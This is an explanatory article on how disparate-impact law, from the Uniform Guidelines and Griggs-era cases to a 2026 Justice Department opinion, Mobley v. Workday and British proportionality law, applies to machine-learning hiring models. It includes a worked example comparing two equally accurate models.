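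Under a long-standing rule of thumb for step 1, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have failed this test, since 12% is about a third of 34%.

### Three kinds of validation

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, an employer can defend a test at step 2 with any of three kinds of validation.

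| Kind of validity | What the employer shows | Example for a call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of work behaviour | High scorers later solve more customers' problems |
| Content | The test represents important aspects of the job | Applicants handle a practice call |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for the job | The test measures patience, and calls require patience |

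Construct validity has a narrower meaning here than in psychology, where it came to cover every kind of evidence about what a test measures. The Guidelines treat it as the hardest of the three kinds of validity to establish. They also say that an employer cannot rely mainly on content validity for a test of intelligence, personality or judgment.

A model's held-out accuracy is a form of criterion-related evidence. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst pointed out in 2016 that this makes the business necessity defence easy to establish for machine learning models. Developers build a model by finding whatever predicts the target, so a competent model's predictions will nearly always correlate with it. The employer's case then depends mostly on whether the target is a good one.

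The Guidelines do address the target. They warn that supervisors' ratings may be biased and tell employers to check every measure of performance for anything that would unfairly change one group's results. An employer that did this might discover, for example, that its supervisors rarely see the night staff they rate.

The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but the correlation must generally be statistically significant at the 5% level. That is a weak requirement in a large sample. With 2,000 workers, a correlation of 0.05 would pass, although the scores would account for only 0.25% of the variation in ratings. The Guidelines therefore call for close review when a test has a low correlation in a large study and a large disparate impact. Premise 5 should work in roughly the same way, with a larger disparity requiring stronger evidence.

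### Supervisors' opinions and training results

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), decided shortly before the agencies wrote the Guidelines, the Supreme Court considered what makes a target acceptable. A North Carolina paper mill used general ability tests to choose workers for skilled jobs. Shortly before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for the mill's staff to carry out. Supervisors compared the workers in each group two at a time and said who did the better job. The psychologist then checked whether the workers they preferred had scored higher on the tests.

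Some of the correlations were statistically significant, but the Court rejected the study. Premise 1 failed because the supervisors had no definition of a "better job", so nobody could know what they were comparing, or whether any two of them meant the same thing. Premise 2 failed because, as the justices also objected, the study covered 105 experienced workers near the top of the mill's job ladders, only four of them Black, while the mill gave the tests to inexperienced applicants for lower jobs.

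The Court was less demanding a year later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., took a test of verbal ability that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. Evidence showed that higher scorers also did better in the police training course. Nobody had shown that test scores or training results predicted job performance, but the majority accepted success in training as a sufficient target.

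The decision is easiest to defend if getting through training is a goal in itself. A recruit who can't follow the course will never become an officer, and the department has an interest in avoiding that. However, the correlation is weak evidence about police work. Scores on a verbal test and in a course with written exams may correlate because both depend on reading and writing.

Davis is also a less direct precedent for Title VII than it seems, because the suit began before the statute covered government employers and the Court applied civil service rules instead. The Guidelines took a middle position, allowing training results as the target only if the employer shows that the training is relevant to the job.

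In the more famous part of Davis, the Court held that a government practice doesn't violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. A challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose. Disparate-impact claims therefore depend on statutes such as Title VII, which Congress can change.

### When an accurate average is no defence

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), nobody disputed the prediction that women live longer than men on average. Because a pension of a given monthly amount therefore costs more to provide for a woman, the department required women to contribute nearly 15% more than men with the same salary, which left the women with less take-home pay.

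The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII. The statute protects individuals, and a true statement about women in general may be false of a particular woman. Suppose women live an average of 20 years after retirement and men 17, with a standard deviation of 8 years in each group. If both follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man outlives a randomly chosen woman about 40% of the time, so many women who paid extra would die before men who paid less.

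The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court accepted that this was true on average, but observed that group insurance always involves such subsidies. Employers already insured fit and unfit workers on the same terms without anyone calling it unfair.

Manhart resembles the objection to treating people as statistics but is narrower. It concerned disparate treatment, because the department used sex itself to decide what each person paid. The 1991 Act explicitly rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, so an employer can't justify giving a model each applicant's sex by showing that it improves the predictions. If the model doesn't use sex, just as the hospital cost score didn't use race, the three steps for disparate impact apply instead, even though the other inputs may reveal much of the same information.

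### Credit rules that ask for statistical soundness

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, makes accuracy a formal test for lenders. For a credit scoring system to qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the lender must base it on data about applicants who did and did not prove creditworthy, design it for a legitimate purpose such as avoiding bad debts, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically.

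A lender with such a system may use age as a predictor, provided that being 62 or older never counts against an applicant. A lender that relies on its staff's judgment has much less freedom to consider age. Neither lender may use race or sex, however well they might predict default.

These conditions suit lenders better than they suit most employers, because default is close to what a lender wants to avoid. Revalidation also gives some protection when borrowers or the economy change. But the definition doesn't require the lender to look for an equally good score that would reject fewer people from a protected group.

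The official commentary on Regulation B long covered that point separately. Under it, a lender's practice might be illegal because of its effects, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed to remove this effects test. Without it, a lender with a statistically sound score would have little more to prove under the regulation, as long as it had not used a forbidden trait or a deliberate substitute for one.

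### When many models are equally accurate

A firm can often build many models that predict a target about equally well but select different people. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. The effect matters at step 3 because a model's accuracy can't show that its disparate impact is necessary if another model is as accurate and has a smaller one.

Suppose the internet provider has 1,000 applicants, 600 White and 400 Black, and can interview 300. Any sensible model picks the 200 strongest, of whom 150 are White and 50 are Black. Each of the 200 has an 80% chance of earning a good rating if hired. Another 300 applicants, half of them White and half Black, compete for the remaining 100 places, and each has a 60% chance.

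Model 1 gives some weight to unbroken employment and picks 90 White and 10 Black applicants from this second group. Model 2 gives that weight to test answers instead and picks 50 of each.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants interviewed | 240 of 600 (40%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Black applicants interviewed | 60 of 400 (15%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Black rate divided by White rate | 0.38 | 0.75 |
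| Interviewees expected to earn a good rating if hired | 220 | 220 |

Both models fail the four-fifths rule, but the disparity is much smaller with Model 2, and the firm loses nothing by switching. A rejected applicant would probably be unable to discover this, because finding Model 2 requires the firm's data. The firm could train hundreds of models in an afternoon. Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should therefore have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use an algorithm.

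In practice, the firm can only estimate each model's accuracy, because nobody knows each applicant's true chance of success. Suppose it tests both models on its 500 held-out workers, and the models disagree on 50 of them. If each model is right on 25 of those 50, their measured accuracy is equal, but the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 percentage points. To reduce that margin to one point, the firm would need about 3,800 workers. A firm that tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest disparity will also be choosing partly on luck, so it should check that model on new data.

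When the evidence leaves such a gap, the legal standard decides who wins. Under the Guidelines, an employer should look for alternatives as part of its validation study and prefer the one with less disparate impact when two procedures are "substantially equally valid". The Office of Legal Counsel would require the worker to prove that the alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account, and would let the employer keep its current procedure if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Under that standard, an applicant who managed to find Model 2 could lose because 500 workers were too few to prove that it was equally effective.

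The cognitive ability test would also fare differently under the two standards. According to the revised estimates by Sackett and colleagues, an employer that drops the test from a set of selection tools loses only a little accuracy. The set without the test might count as substantially equal to the full set, but the employer could argue that it is not "equally effective".

Employers may worry that choosing Model 2 because it selects more Black applicants for interviews is itself discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact suit. But the majority also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race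 a fair opportunity. A firm therefore faces less legal risk if it compares models before it scores any applicants.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It still keeps step 3, which an employer can hardly satisfy without comparing results by group.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

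The opinion would change all three steps, as the table shows.

| Issue | 1978 Guidelines | 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the disparity | If the whole hiring process has a disparate impact, the employer examines each part | The worker proves that the particular practice caused it |
| Business necessity | The employer validates the practice | The practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose |
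| Hiring tests | Job-related once the employer has shown it | Presumptively job-related |
| Alternatives | The employer investigates them | The worker proves that one is equally effective |

The argument for these changes starts from the Constitution. In outline, it runs:

1. The government may not discriminate by race, or pressure employers to do so.
2. Nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some protected group.
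3. If employers can defend their qualifications only with difficulty, they will avoid liability by adjusting their results by race.
4. Courts and agencies should therefore read Title VII to cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The third premise is about how employers behave, and the main evidence for it is the New Haven case. New Haven discarded its exam for fear of being sued, so the pressure can be real. The former EEOC officials who responded to the opinion on July 1 say the opinion identifies no evidence of such pressure in general, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Employers can also respond to the law by improving their requirements. Burrows says it has led them to replace arbitrary height and weight limits and unnecessary degree requirements with criteria that fit the job.

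Griggs is a difficult precedent for the fourth premise. The Office of Legal Counsel lists aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two requirements that Duke Power lost over, among those that are presumptively job-related. The Office replies that Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of the new tests created at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, whatever the trial court found. That may well be true, but the Supreme Court instead reasoned that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

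The former officials add that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't require a motive. They also object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about electoral districts that a state had deliberately drawn by race. The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), points out that the opinion draws on *Wards Cove* even though Congress overrode that case's ruling on the burden of persuasion.

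The critics have the stronger argument about the presumption. The 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and defines that word to include persuading the court. A presumption in the employer's favour comes close to restoring what Congress removed. The opinion has more support on alternatives. The Supreme Court said in Albemarle that workers must show that an alternative exists, and four justices wrote in 1988 that cost is relevant to whether it is equally effective. The 1991 Act adopted the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before Wards Cove, so the 1988 opinion still carries some weight.

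The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the burden of validation. It counts 34 essential documentation items in the Guidelines for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and cites a scholar who says typical employers find the requirements incomprehensible. The objection is reasonable for a small firm with a home-made test, but less persuasive for a company that sells a predictive model to thousands of employers. Two of the opinion's examples are a full description of how the employer measured performance and the averages and spread of the test results, both of which a developer needs to train the model properly.

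For the internet provider, the difference between the two standards is large. Almost any trained model is "helpful" in the sense that its scores correlate somewhat with ratings. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the provider would probably not have to show that ratings reflect performance or that past hires resemble new applicants. It could then defend itself with less evidence than an ordinary held-out test provides.

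### Where the rules stand

The opinion doesn't change the statute or bind any court. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, which asked for it. Workers and state agencies can still sue. Lawyers and scholars quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the opinion as preparation for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider Griggs. In October 2026 the Court agreed to hear an admissions case about how to prove intentional discrimination, but it could decide that case without settling what business necessity means.

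Federal enforcement had largely stopped before the opinion appeared. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the EEOC complied (National Law Review). In October 2026 the commission also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. It planned to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal later went to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective July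 31, though it says federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods. NT Lakis's *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* says this changed little for private employers, because the EEOC's own version remained valid at that point.

Withdrawing the Guidelines could hurt employers as well as workers. An employer would still have to prove business necessity if a worker sued, but it would no longer have an official method for doing so. Courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles, since they reflect decades of research and Supreme Court decisions.

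The EEOC has separately proposed to stop requiring employers to keep records for analysing their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Economists told Bloomberg that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of their employment practices in recent years. A firm that doesn't record its results by group can't find out that it is using Model 1.

Some states and cities require more of employers. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using postcodes as a proxy for one. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's disparate-impact law to automated hiring systems and treat an employer's bias testing as relevant evidence. New York State's standard keeps job-relatedness, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives, according to the National Law Review's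 *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It is unclear whether the Justice Department's constitutional argument would also threaten state laws.

New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The audits compare selection rates or scores between groups, much as the four-fifths rule does. They don't have to show that a tool predicts anything, so a tool that picked applicants at random could pass.

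### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools will probably depend on a different defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday itself in 2023. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions.

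In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software screens out applicants, but she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, which could make the case very large. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software has a disparate impact or predicts job performance.

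Age claims come under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel says its opinion doesn't address them. That doesn't necessarily help Mobley, because an employer can defend a practice under that statute by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court has said this defense doesn't require asking whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, so Workday could defeat the age claim with an accurate and reasonable model even if an equally accurate one would reject fewer older applicants. Mobley's race claim comes under Title VII and its three steps instead.

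### The British test of proportionality

Britain puts more of the burden on employers. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless the employer can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Courts take this to mean the practice must be appropriate and reasonably necessary, so the employer must address alternatives in its own defence.

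*Essop v Home Office* (2017) shows how this could apply to an opaque score. The Home Office required civil servants to pass a skills test before promotion. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates didn't have to explain it, because the statistics could establish the disadvantage and the employer could still try to justify the test. In Britain, applicants rejected by the internet provider's model could similarly rely on the difference in interview rates without knowing how the model works, and the firm would have to explain why it needed Model 1 when it could have used Model 2.
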